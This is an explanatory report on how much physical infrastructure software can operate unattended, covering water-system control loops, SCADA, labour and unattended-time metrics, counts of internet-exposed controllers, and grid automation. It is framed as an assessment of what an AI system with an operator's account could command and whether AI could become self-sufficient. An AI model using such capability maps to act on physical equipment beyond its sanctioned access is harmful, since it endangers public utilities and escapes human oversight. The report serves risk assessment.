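# How much physical infrastructure software can already operate, and where people are still needed

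## How a software command moves a physical object

Software already operates much of the machinery that modern life depends on. Programs open and close valves in refineries, switch circuits on power grids, move goods through warehouses, control the temperature in office buildings and unlock their doors. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this work operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), defines the term as any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do.

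Anyone judging what an AI system could do in the physical world needs to know how much of this equipment software can run by itself and where it still needs people. The equipment's owners have asked a similar question for decades, because staff cost money and pumps are often a long drive from the office.

### One command, from tank to pump

A small waterworks might have one well, one electric pump and one tank on a hill. Households draw water from the tank all day, so the level falls, and something has to start the pump before the tank runs dry.

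The chain begins with a sensor, a device that measures a physical property and sends the measurement on. For water a common choice is a pressure probe near the bottom of the tank, since deeper water presses harder. The probe converts the pressure into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, in proportion to the depth. If its range is 0 to 6 metres, a current of *I* milliamperes stands for a depth of

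6 × (*I* − 4) / 16 metres,

so 12 milliamperes means 3 metres of water. The scale starts at 4 because a cut wire carries no current at all, and a scale starting at 0 would make a cut wire look like an empty tank. Real installations make use of this. Graham Nasby (2020), in *New Control System and HMI Screens for a Municipal Ground Water Well*, describes how the water utility of Guelph, Ontario, where he is an engineer, rebuilt the controls of a station called the Emma Well. If the current from the level probe in that well strays outside the 4–20 range, the pump stops.

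The current runs to a controller, which in a waterworks is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that runs the control loops of a machine or plant. Its program compares the measured level with a setpoint, or target value, to determine what command to send. For a pump that is either on or off, engineers generally enter two levels, such as start at 3 metres and stop at 5, because with only one the pump would switch on and off repeatedly as the water rose and fell slightly around that level.

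When the level drops below 3 metres, the PLC switches on one of its outputs. The output signal is far too weak to turn a pump, so it goes to a motor starter, a heavy-duty switch that connects the motor to the mains. The starter and motor together are the actuator, the equipment that turns a signal into motion or flow. Valves and circuit breakers are also actuators. The software only controls the switch, and the energy to run the motor comes from the mains. A very small computer can therefore move a very large object, but only if somebody has already connected that object to a power source and a switch.

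In Guelph, the PLC has to keep sending the run signal for as long as the pump should run. According to Nasby, this is so that the pump stops at once if the PLC faults or loses power, because the signal then drops out.

As the tank on the hill fills, the probe's current rises, and at 5 metres the PLC turns off the signal. This is a control loop: a sensor takes a reading, a controller computes a response and an actuator carries it out. NIST calls this loop closed because the output (water in the tank) feeds back into the input (the level reading). An open loop runs on fixed settings, so a pump running only on a schedule would keep pumping into a full tank. In manual mode, people do all the controlling. One installation can switch between these modes. ManufacturingTomorrow (2021), a trade publication, describes a utility district with 32 tank and pump stations whose program switches between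 running the pumps by schedule and running them by level.

Most plants have many loops. At the Emma Well, the PLC also measures the flow of water and adjusts a small pump that feeds in chlorine solution to reach a target concentration. Changing that setpoint on a screen changes how much chlorine goes into the mains water without anyone touching a valve. Loops can also be nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes and notes that people may be unable to meet the timing some processes need. In those cases, the process can't run without automation.

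### The operator's screen

None of the steps so far involves a person. Operators watch and command many controllers from a distance through supervisory control software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A typical system has a server in a control centre, a PLC or similar unit at each remote site, and links between them by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The server requests readings from every site at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples). It displays the readings, raises alarms and can send back new setpoints.

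Guelph's system serves about 140,000 people from 35 facilities, with roughly 55 PLCs, 750 instruments, 75 large pumps and 65 motorised valves. Most values on the operators' screens refresh every two seconds. An operator can start the Emma Well pump by setting it to manual on the screen, clicking a start button and confirming in a dialog box. The PLC then sends the starter the same run signal that its own program would have sent, so the motor turns in the same way. It would also do so if other software, rather than an operator, entered the commands on the screen.

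In other systems, a person decides whether to act. NIST describes monitoring systems in which the sensors are not wired to the actuators. For example, when a sensor detects that a server room is too hot, someone in a control centre uses software to turn on an extra air conditioner.

At a waterworks, the control loop can usually keep running without the operator's screen. The City of Tehama controls its drinking water system through a cloud service, and Wastewater Digest reports that if the connection fails, the system continues on preprogrammed default settings. According to a West Virginia University brief on SCADA for water systems, staff spend less time watching the tank and have more time for other duties, such as the reports that state and federal regulators require.

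### Four properties that people run together

People discussing automated infrastructure often confuse four claims about a piece of equipment: that it is automatic, that it can be controlled remotely, that it is exposed to the internet, and that it can run with nobody present. Each can be true almost independently of the others.

Equipment is automatic if it acts without a person deciding on each action. It doesn't have to be networked. The float valve in a toilet cistern, for example, is automatic but can't be opened by a remote command. Much equipment is both automatic and networked. *Applications in Action* (2021), by the equipment vendor Mission Communications, reports that in the RiverSouth water system, a transducer measures the level in the storage tank and the system sends on and off commands to distant wells and booster pumps.

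Equipment is remotely controllable if someone with the right access can command it over a network. It need not be automatic, since a distant operator may be making every decision. A person on site may also be able to override network commands. Guelph requires a physical switch on every motor starter and motorised valve so that someone on site can bypass the PLC and run the device by hand, which engineers call manual operation.

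"Internet-exposed" is a much narrower description than "remotely controllable", covering only equipment that accepts connections from anywhere on the public internet. Guelph links its facilities by a private fibre-optic network, with private wireless links that take over within 45 seconds if a cable breaks, so its pumps are remotely controllable but not internet-exposed. RiverSouth's operator works through a web portal and a phone app, so a login page presumably faces the internet, but it is unclear whether the controllers behind it would accept a direct connection from an outsider. Whether equipment is internet-exposed matters a great deal to an intruder, but hardly at all to an AI system that the utility has given an operator's account.

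The last property, running with nobody present, doesn't follow from the other three, though people often infer it from them. Many highly automatic plants keep a crew in the control room around the clock, and NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. A system's unattended running time is the time until its first human step is due. A human step is a task that a person must do on site or must approve.

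In Guelph, water staff work from 8 to 4 on weekdays, with an operator on call after hours, so the system runs without its regular shift for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. After a brief power cut, the PLC at the Emma Well waits until the supply has been steady for two minutes before the well restarts automatically. The station keeps trying to restart for up to 20 minutes, and if that fails, an alarm calls out the operator. Some faults lock the pump off until a person resets it. For example, this happens when the water in the well drops below a set depth for 30 seconds. An operator can do that reset from a screen miles away, so a person has to approve the restart but doesn't have to travel to the well.

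Two stations that look equally automated on an ordinary day can depend on people to different degrees in a long power cut. The Emma Well has a connection for a generator and a manual transfer switch, so somebody has to go there within hours to throw the switch. Burkes Well, in the same city and under the same programming standards, has a permanently installed generator and an automatic transfer switch, so it doesn't need a visit at least until its fuel runs low. It is a much larger question whether AI systems could ever do all such visiting, refuelling and repair themselves, and so become what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI.

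### Why hands come into it

Interest in how software moves physical objects comes partly from an observation about robots known as Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that this is because natural selection has had a billion years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and not yet very good.

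Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age alone does not make it hard for computers, because basic communication is also old and computers communicate far faster than people do. The skill must also have been valuable enough to come under strong natural selection. People end up with similar ability in such skills, which makes the skills seem easy. Hardly anyone is ten times better than another person at picking up a cup, whereas some mathematicians may well be ten times more productive than others. Erdil therefore predicted that AI would automate the reasoning parts of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

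Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports around 17,000 touch receptors in the human hand, and 17 and 94 tactile sensors in two robot hands, though sensor counts are a crude measure of dexterity. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He argues that researchers remember the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and forget the thousands that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, since computer vision was a stock example of it until deep learning made vision much easier around 2012. These are reasons not to use the paradox as a forecast, but machines did learn to play chess long before they could handle the pieces.

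Software can operate a great deal of equipment by sending commands, without anyone touching it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Some people nevertheless conclude that an AI without capable hands has little physical power. The essay *Contra EY*, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that even a vastly superhuman AI would for a very long time depend on human hands for research and development in the real world. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* gives this some support, reporting that graduate students spend years learning laboratory procedures that no protocol fully captures. At the Emma Well, a click starts the pump, but somebody has to drive over to operate the transfer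 switch.

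## Which steps in a facility run on commands and which need a person

Judging how far software can run a facility starts with a list of every recurring task. The list has to cover a full cycle of bringing in supplies, starting up, running normally, switching machines or products, inspecting, dealing with faults, repairing and restarting. For a waterworks, the cycle lasts at least a year because some jobs happen only once a year. Most of the tasks can be found in the operating manual and maintenance log, and the jobs that outsiders do can be found in the invoices.

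The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Preventive Maintenance for Small Public Water Systems Using Ground Water* (2018) recommends that every day operators check the chemical tanks, feed pumps, well pumps and locks, and measure the chlorine in the water. Each week they should check the alarms and backup power. They should send samples to a laboratory every month, recalibrate the chemical feed pumps every three months, and overhaul those pumps and flush the mains once a year.

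The assessor then records whether each task is actuated, whether it is remotely controllable, who holds access, and when it next needs a person.

A task is actuated if an actuator does the physical part. The assessor often has to split a broad task before classifying it. "Keep the water chlorinated", for example, involves a pump that injects chlorine solution, a person who refills the pump's supply tank, and a person who tests the water in the distribution pipes. An actuated task can't be controlled remotely if the only switch is on the wall beside the equipment. If the equipment is connected to a network, the utility's operators, an equipment vendor or a cloud provider may have access, and an AI system can give only the commands its account allows.

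Some reasons a task needs a person are much easier to remove than others. Many waterworks feed chlorine from a day tank, a small container that staff refill from bulk storage. In Illinois, binding design rules for community water supplies forbid filling day tanks automatically (Illinois Pollution Control Board, *Section 604.120 Piping Identification* and the sections around it). The rules do allow a motor-driven transfer pump, so the person may only have to start a motor, which software could easily do. Changing the rules would remove the need for a person at that step, but someone would still have to replace a worn diaphragm in a feed pump.

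### A small waterworks, task by task

The table below applies the procedure to an imaginary waterworks with two well pumps, two chlorine feed pumps, a tank on a hill, and 80 hand-operated valves and hydrants under and along the streets.

Most of the intervals come from EPA. The 30 hours for the day tank is the maximum advised in the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), a design guide by regulators from ten US states and Ontario. The delivery interval is based on an assumed 30-day stock of chlorine. Illinois requires storage space for at least that much. The working hours are illustrative.

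| Task | Actuated? | Remotely controllable? | Who holds access | When it next needs a person | Human hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop the well pumps | Yes | Yes | PLC, operator | After a fault | 0 |
| Dose chlorine in proportion to flow | Yes | Yes | PLC, operator | After a fault | 0 |
| Change over between the two well pumps | Yes | Yes | PLC, operator | After a fault | 0 |
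| Record levels, flows and pump hours | Sensors only | Readings only | Operator | After a fault | 0 |
| Refill the day tank | No | No | Operator on site | Within 30 hours | 6 |
| Deliver chlorine solution | No | No | Supplier's driver | Within 30 days | 1 |
| Test chlorine and take laboratory samples | No | No | Operator, laboratory | Daily, monthly | 10 |
| Look over pumps, tank and locks | No | No | Operator on site | Daily | 15 |
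| Recalibrate feed pumps, work the hand valves | No | No | Operator on site | Every 3 to 12 months | 2 |
| Check and repair well pumps, then restart | Restart only | Restart only | Electrician, pump contractor, operator | Yearly, and after a failure | 2 |

Any single figure for how automated this waterworks is depends on what is counted. Counting devices gives about 5%, since the four pumps respond to commands and the 80 valves and hydrants do not. This understates the automation because it gives a hydrant that nobody touches for a year the same weight as a pump that runs every day. In a plant with thousands of networked sensors and a few big hand valves, the same method would overstate it.

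Counting by output gives 100% automation, since every litre passes through an automatic pump. That figure is just as misleading, because every litre also depends on someone having refilled the day tank.

Labour hours are closer to what most people want to know, but they need a baseline, which is how long the work would take without the machines. Here, an attendant would have to watch the tank, switch the pumps, adjust the chlorine and write down readings day and night, or 720 hours in a 30-day month. The other six tasks take 36 hours with or without the machines. The machines therefore do 720 of 756 hours, or 95%. If a ten-minute check every hour were enough, the baseline for the first four tasks would be only 120 hours, and the automated share would drop to 77% with no change at the waterworks. An inflated baseline makes any facility look highly automated, so anyone who quotes a share of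 labour should also give the baseline.

### Output per hour and unattended running time

The share of labour hours leads directly to a measure of productivity. Suppose that a facility produces a quantity *Q* with *H* hours of human labour, and that machines then take over a share *a* of those hours. People now work (1 − *a*)*H* hours for the same output. Output per human hour rises from *Q*/*H* to *Q*/((1 − *a*)*H*), which is an increase by a factor of

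1 / (1 − *a*).

At 50% automation the factor is 2, at 90% it is 10 and at 99% it is 100. The factor rises faster as automation nears 100%, so going from 98% to 99% doubles the output per remaining human hour. At 100% the formula has no finite value because there are no human hours to divide by.

The remaining hours must include any work that the automation creates. For plants that treat river or lake water unattended, the Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board expects staff to check the communication and control system at least weekly. Leaving out these hours overstates *a*, and at high levels of automation even a small overstatement inflates the factor a lot.

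Unattended running time depends on when the human steps fall due, however long each of them takes. Let essential step *i* be necessary every *tᵢ* hours, and suppose that someone last did it *sᵢ* hours ago. It falls due in *tᵢ* − *sᵢ* hours, and the facility can run unattended until the earliest of these deadlines:

*U* = the smallest value of (*tᵢ* − *sᵢ*).

If staff have just completed every step, all the *sᵢ* are zero and *U* is the shortest interval on the list. If they filled a 30-hour day tank 20 hours ago, it has ten hours left.

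A plant can be highly productive per hour of labour and still be unable to run for long without people. Suppose a plant that used to need 100 hours of labour a month now needs one. It is 99% automated, and each hour of work yields a hundred times as much as before, however the monthly hour is divided. If it is split into 24 visits of two and a half minutes, each to top up a 30-hour tank, the chemical runs out 30 hours after the last visit. If all the work is done in one monthly visit, the plant can run for a month between visits.

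### Working out both measures for the waterworks

At the imaginary waterworks, *a* is 720/756, so output per human hour is 756/36 = 21 times what it would be with a round-the-clock attendant.

How long the plant can run unattended depends on the standard the water has to meet. If the utility must follow EPA's daily routine, someone has to visit within 24 hours. If the water only has to stay chlorinated, the limit is the day tank, which holds 30 hours' supply of chlorine. The pumps may keep running after the chlorine runs out. Illinois requires automatic plants to have an interlock that stops the chemical feeder when the well pump stops, but the interlock doesn't stop the well pump when the feeder runs dry. Customers might receive undisinfected water for weeks, until a pump or the power failed. Even then, they could draw on stored water for a while, since Illinois normally calls for elevated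 storage equal to an average day's use.

The deadlines also have to fit the staff's working week. Weekday shifts like Guelph's leave a facility unstaffed for 64 hours, from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. With a 30-hour tank, somebody would have to come in twice over the weekend.

Improvements to the waterworks can raise one measure and barely change the other. Suppose the utility installed instruments and cameras to do all the daily inspections and tests, and found a way to automate the monthly samples too. That would remove 25 of the 36 human hours and raise the productivity factor from 21 to about 69, but the chlorine would still run out after 30 hours.

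A bigger tank has the opposite effect. Rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require a tank that feeds the dosing pumps to hold at least one day's supply and normally allow up to 20 days' supply. For sodium hypochlorite, a common form of chlorine solution, the limit is 45 days if the facility has a scale or another approved way of measuring daily use. Switching from a 30-hour tank to a 45-day one multiplies the time between refills by 36 but saves only about six hours of work a month, so the productivity factor rises from 21 to about 25. Sodium hypochlorite slowly decomposes in storage, so the feed rate has to rise to make up for it. Still, if the daily inspection isn't counted as essential, a larger tank extends unattended running time far more than a lot of sophisticated software would.

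How often a person has to inspect a site also depends on what the site does. The New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules requires inspections twice a year for vaults that only reduce water pressure, monthly for pumping stations that don't treat the water, weekly for nitrate treatment, and daily for treatment of bacteria above the legal limit. A utility can therefore most easily leave its simplest sites running unattended for long periods.

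Breakdowns are harder to include in the calculation because they aren't scheduled. Illinois requires waterworks to be able to meet maximum demand with any one pump out of service, so the first pump failure at a compliant plant needn't interrupt the supply, but other faults may. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 20 devices, each with an independent 1% chance of stopping it in a given month. The probability of a month without a stoppage is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The shortest scheduled interval is therefore only an upper limit on how long the plant can run unattended.

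### How such judgements go wrong

Restarting tends to be the step where visitors most overestimate a facility's automation, because they usually see the facility running normally. At the imaginary waterworks they would see the first four tasks in the table, all of which run without people. The Illinois Pollution Control Board accepts equipment that automatically shuts down a treatment process only if the restart is manual, except at plants that treat only groundwater in equipment closed to contamination. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board likewise rules out automatic start-up after a major alarm at unattended river and lake plants. It also wants a certified operator on standby at all times, near enough to respond, and a visit at least once a day. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition of the board's guide as current, so an assessor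 of a real plant should check these points there. A plant of this kind could run smoothly for months and still need a person to restart it after its first serious fault. A manual restart may mean either a click in a distant office or a trip to the site, so the table should record which.

Another common error is to treat monitoring as control. Illinois requires automatic pumping stations to have signalling equipment that reports when the station is out of service. An operator can learn from this signal that the pump has stopped, but may have no way to restart it remotely. Under the board's guide, operators of unattended surface water plants must be able to adjust and control the equipment from the off-site station as well as observe it. For each reading on a screen, an assessor should therefore ask which command would change it and which actuator would carry out that command. Even a working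 control may not fix the problem. If the chlorine level is falling because the day tank is empty, raising the setpoint will not help, because the feed pump has nothing to pump.

A water system also relies on people who aren't on its payroll, and they are easy to overlook if you check only the staff rota. EPA tells operators to have an electrician check the current drawn by the well pumps at least once a year, and warns them not to do it themselves because it can be dangerous. It suggests using certified divers to inspect storage tanks without draining them. An outside laboratory tests the monthly samples, and a driver delivers the chlorine.

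Leaving the contractors and the driver out of the waterworks calculation would remove only 3 of the 36 human hours, so the productivity factor would barely change. But the running time could be badly wrong, because with a 45-day tank and automatic testing, the next person needed might well be the driver or a pump contractor.

An assessor has to decide how far up the supply chain to look. For a single waterworks, it is usually enough to look only at the site and record how many days of each supply are in stock. The larger question of whether AI could be self-sufficient requires looking well beyond the site, and Cotra has called for a map of the human tasks in AI production to help answer it.

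## What counts of connected controllers show and miss

An assessor with access to one site can check which of its equipment responds to commands, but nobody can do that for a whole country. People who want to know how much equipment software could reach therefore often quote counts of industrial controllers on the public internet. The best-known recent figure comes from Censys, a US company that scans the internet and sells access to the results. Censys (2026) found an average of about 134,000 distinct hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, roughly 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. A host is an internet address that responds, not necessarily a controller.

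Figures like this measure internet exposure, so they leave out equipment that is remotely controllable only over private networks.

### How a scan finds a controller

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program called a scanner to try them all. At each address, the scanner tries to connect to the ports, or numbered channels, that industrial equipment commonly uses. If something answers, the scanner starts an exchange in an industrial protocol, a shared language for controllers and the software that supervises them. A device that completes the exchange often returns its maker and model. The company running the scanner stores the reply in a database that customers can search.

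*All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) found that a search for open ports alone returned about 23 times as many hosts as a search that required a completed exchange. Most of the extra hosts were running unrelated services on the same port numbers or were simple decoys. Applying the stricter test to Censys' raw data, the paper found around 150,000 hosts running at least one of 17 industrial protocols.

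The reply rarely shows what the device does. A controller that runs a town's only well may answer the same way as one that runs a fountain. The device's owner is also hard to identify. In *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), Censys explains that many exposed devices sit in pump houses, substations and remote well sites, where a mobile connection may be the only option. The registration record for a mobile connection's internet address often names the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment.

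Mladenov and colleagues managed to check a few cases. One of the largest energy providers in Northern Europe confirmed that a device on its network was real and that it had exposed the device by accident. Four industrial plants in Germany had not replied after 90 days, and their controllers were still online.

### Why the totals cannot be subtracted from one another

Censys counted 129,000 exposed hosts in 2024 and 134,000 in 2026, a rise of about 4%. Its November 2024 press release, *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024), gives a higher figure because it counts services, and one host can run several. Comparing that figure with the 2026 host count would wrongly suggest a fall of 11,000.

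The size of even that small rise depends on how the data are cleaned. In July, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported Censys' figure for early 2026 as 138,000. In August, Censys rechecked the hosts and removed some that it judged were probably not industrial devices. The correction eliminated almost half of the apparent growth since 2024.

Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, publishes a higher total. Its *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025. This counts every address seen at any time in the month, so a device that changes address can appear twice. It also covers 15 protocols, up from 13 in the previous year's edition. The total for the original 13 was about 170,000, so the longer list added some 10,000 addresses without any new machines being connected. One of the additions is a program that runs on ordinary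 computers and reports the state of their backup batteries.

The security researcher Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared counts from three scanners in April 2024. Censys listed 237,200 industrial devices, the search engine Shodan 111,100 and the nonprofit Shadowserver 61,700. Restricting Censys to common industrial protocols cut its figure to 106,200, close to Shodan's. The scanners still differed greatly on individual protocols. For Modbus, a widely used protocol from 1979, Censys found 54,770 devices, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300.

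| Source of the count | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 2024 | 145,000 | Services |
| Censys | 2024 | 129,000 | Hosts |
| Censys | Early 2026 | 134,000 | Hosts |
| Umbelino | 2025 | 180,000 | Addresses seen in a month, 15 protocols |
| Mladenov and colleagues | January 2025 | 150,000 | Hosts, including suspected decoys |
| Kopriva, from Shodan | April 2024 | 111,100 | Devices that Shodan labels industrial |

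A loose definition can greatly inflate a count. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) reports nearly 20 million exposed devices "related" to operational technology in 2024, up from 6 million a year earlier. The 2024 total is more than 100 times that of any other scanner in the table. Counts from different years are comparable only if the same scanner used the same definition and filters throughout.

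### One family of controllers, counted several ways

The US manufacturer Rockwell Automation sells controllers under the Allen-Bradley brand. In the summer of 2026, attackers interfered with some of them at American waterworks. The security company Forescout (2026) searched Shodan's records for Rockwell devices and found 7,814 for March 2020, 4,169 for June 2026 and 4,407 for 3 August 2026.

The 47% fall over six years is fairly good evidence that fewer Rockwell devices now respond to strangers over the internet. The rise of 238 in the last two months is much weaker evidence of a real change, because a Censys researcher has described swings of about a thousand devices in either direction as common in the company's data. Censys' own count of Rockwell hosts fell over roughly the same period, from 5,219 in April (Paganini, *Censys finds 5,219 devices exposed to attacks by Iranian APTs*, 2026)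 to 4,148 on 30 July (Censys, *CISA Alert*, 2026).

For the United States alone, Censys counted 2,945 Rockwell hosts and Forescout 2,844. Another security company, Flare, counted 1,610. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) attributes the difference from Censys to the scanners' coverage and the way they interpret replies. Those factors can't fully explain the gap between Flare and Forescout, which both searched Shodan within days of each other. The search terms probably matter, and so does the period covered. When Flare collected results over a month, it found 2,810 devices after removing decoys, compared with 1,512 in a single search.

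Changes of address seem to explain little of that last gap, since Cheek found that only 28 of 2,623 devices had used more than one address during the month. Most of the others seem to drop off the network temporarily when their connections fail. A waterworks that searches for its own equipment only once may therefore miss devices that are online on other days.

Cheek also found that about a third of the Rockwell hosts in Censys' data were mobile modems with a controller somewhere behind them. Many others had adjacent addresses. In a sample of 434 US hosts, grouping adjacent addresses left 285 clusters, or about 1.52 hosts per cluster. One run of 19 addresses in Georgia, all with identical software, looked like a single deployment. If each cluster is one installation, dividing the 2,945 US hosts by 1.52 gives roughly 1,900 installations.

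The correction is rough because a phone company may give neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, and one site may have addresses on two networks. The sample also wasn't random. Cheek estimates with moderate confidence that 1,600 to 2,100 US installations are reachable at any moment, which seems about as precise as the data allow.

These counts don't measure how many Rockwell controllers software can operate remotely. If a utility moves a controller behind a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection open only to approved users, it disappears from Forescout's count, but the operator can still run it from home. The number of remotely controllable Rockwell devices may well have grown while the number of exposed ones fell by almost half.

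### What share of all controllers is exposed

Turning a count into a share requires the number of PLCs in service, and there appears to be no defensible published estimate of it. Trade statistics track the world's stock of industrial robots, but not of all industrial control devices. To compare countries, Umbelino wanted totals for all such devices, found that they rarely exist, and used industrial energy consumption instead. The range below is therefore built on assumptions.

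In Mladenov and colleagues' data for April 2024, after removing suspected decoys, about 27,000 exposed hosts used seven protocols that mainly serve PLCs and similar controllers. Another 49,000 used Modbus, which is also common in meters and sensors. This puts the number of exposed PLCs between about 27,000 and 76,000, ignoring a little double counting of hosts that use more than one protocol.

The number of PLCs in service is roughly annual sales multiplied by the years each one lasts. If manufacturers sell between 1 and 5 million PLCs a year and each lasts between 10 and 20 years, the world has between 10 and 100 million of them. Neither the sales range nor the lifespan range comes from a survey, and both are deliberately wide.

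| PLCs in service | Share exposed, if 27,000 are | Share exposed, if 76,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.27% | 0.76% |
| 30 million | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 0.03% | 0.08% |

The exposed share is below 1% in every case. It would reach 5% only if the world had about 1.5 million PLCs, which looks far too few. Guelph's water utility has roughly 55 for 140,000 people, and at that ratio the United States would have about 130,000 in drinking water alone. Guelph may be better automated than most cities, but the 130,000 excludes all US factories, refineries and power stations, as well as the rest of the world.

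### What inflates the counts

Security researchers and companies put decoys called honeypots on the internet, which imitate industrial devices to attract intruders and record what they do. To identify them, Mladenov and colleagues looked for replies containing the default settings of known decoy software, hosts in commercial data centres, where a real pump controller is unlikely to be, and hosts with an unusual number of open ports. They classed 15% of the hosts as suspected decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. The share was 92% for one rarely used protocol.

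These figures are much higher than the scanners' own labels suggest. In the same month, April 2024, Kopriva found that Censys had labelled only 307 of 106,200 devices as decoys, and suspected that the real number was far higher. Yaben Lopezosa's doctoral thesis (2026), *Identifying systemic cyber-security weaknesses in Internet-facing OT and consumer IoT networks*, estimates that noise makes up a fifth of the results in the literature, which fits Mladenov and colleagues' range. Some decoys are easy to spot, such as the 42 supposed Rockwell controllers that Cheek found on rented cloud servers, all with the same serial number. But filters miss others and can throw out real devices, so a filtered count may be too high or too low.

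Many of the genuine devices have little to do with industry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*, Censys found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but only 18,000 after it excluded protocols known to be for building control. The other 22,000 are relevant to a study of office heating but not to one of factories. Some devices, such as many fuel gauges, mostly supply readings.

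Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products and so have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. Cheek's article includes an advertisement for Flare's exposure monitoring, and Censys sells a service for monitoring critical infrastructure. But Censys lowered its own total in August, and Cheek mainly argues that published counts overstate the number of installations by about half. The commercial incentive is therefore more a reason to check the definitions behind the counts than to dismiss the data.

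### What the scans miss

The omissions matter more for judging how much infrastructure can be operated by software. Guelph's PLCs, for example, are on a private network, so none of these totals would include them.

Company networks like Guelph's are one large gap in these counts, and suppliers' remote access is another. The firm that built a packaging machine or a compressor may keep a connection to it for diagnosing faults and changing settings. A scanner might find the login page of the supplier's gateway but not the machines behind it, and there can be one or hundreds.

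Scans find only some of the equipment on mobile networks, because phone companies also sell private connections that give a modem an address outsiders can't reach. Cheek notes that no external scan can detect equipment connected this way. Forescout recommends that utilities move their modems to such networks or behind a VPN, so its count will show less about remote control as more utilities follow that advice.

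A controller that uses a cloud service usually opens the connection to the provider's server itself. Commands can come back over that connection, so the controller never has to accept incoming connections. Umbelino reports that some modern controllers can send data directly to cloud platforms. The City of Tehama's water system works through a cloud service, and a scan could easily miss its controllers.

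Scans also miss some exposed equipment. Cheek searched for older Allen-Bradley controllers that use an earlier protocol and found 41 in the United States, 34 of which were absent from the usual data. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report* covers only IPv4, so it omits any device reachable only through IPv6, the newer addressing system.

An assessor needs the owner's network diagrams, the suppliers' maintenance contracts and the bills for mobile connections to work out what an AI system with an operator's account could command. The owner's records may also be incomplete. According to Censys, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in July 2026 that operators, vendors and contractors may have installed modems that nobody documented.

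## Power grids, pipelines and waterworks

Electricity grids are among the most heavily automated networks in the world. They store very little energy, so power stations have to match their output to demand from one second to the next, which is too fast for operators to do by hand. Much of the grids' automation runs over private links that an internet scan can't detect.

### Power stations and high-voltage lines

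In a conventional power station, steam, hot gas or falling water turns a generator. All such generators on a connected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when customers draw more power than the stations supply, and the frequency rises when they draw less.

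Each large generator has a governor, a control loop that measures the speed and adjusts the valve or gate that admits the steam, fuel or water. It acts without a message from anyone. Engineers usually set it so that output changes in proportion to frequency:

Δ*P* = −*P* × (Δ*f* / *f*) / *R*,

where *P* is the generator's rated output, *f* is the normal frequency and *R* is a constant called the droop, often about 5%. If the frequency of a 60-hertz grid rises by 0.092 hertz, a 500-megawatt generator with this setting cuts its output by about 15 megawatts. The real figure is slightly lower because governors usually ignore very small deviations.

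Governors stop the frequency from drifting further, but they don't bring it back to normal. Automatic generation control does that. This is software in a control centre that sends new setpoints to power stations every few seconds, based on a quantity called the area control error:

(actual exports − scheduled exports) + *B* × (actual frequency − normal frequency).

Exports here are flows to neighbouring grids, and *B* converts hertz into megawatts. A positive error means the area is generating too much, so the software lowers the stations' output. Operators can monitor this process without intervening.

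People make the slower decisions, such as which power stations should be available tomorrow. In Spain, power station owners offer their output in a market, and Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the country's high-voltage grid, says its role is to make sure the outcome is secure. People also drive the coal trains and overhaul the turbines. Souder (2026), head of system operations at PJM, which runs the largest US grid, writes in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that owners shut down power stations and lines for maintenance in spring and autumn, leaving a significant part of the generating fleet out of service for days or weeks.

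High-voltage lines meet at substations, where circuit breakers can cut off a line or a transformer. A breaker opens when it receives a signal from an operator in the control room or from a protective relay, a device that detects short circuits. Operators can typically work most breakers on a high-voltage grid remotely, and many substations have no staff. The intruders who cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 also operated breakers remotely.

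Repairing a power line takes both remote commands and manual work on site. A control engineer first writes a switching order, listing every switch to operate and the sequence, and then opens the breakers at both ends of the line. The repair crew can't rely on the control-room display alone to know the line is safe, so someone makes sure there is a visible gap in the circuit and locks the switch open. The crew then test that the line is dead and clamp earthing cables to it. After the repair, they undo each step and report that they are clear before the engineer turns the power back on. An AI system with an operator's account could write the order and open the breakers, but people would still have to do most of the work.

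### Local lines and smart meters

The local lines that run from substations to streets usually have less automation. On the simplest lines, a fault anywhere cuts off everybody until a crew finds it. Many utilities have therefore added switches that software can operate by radio.

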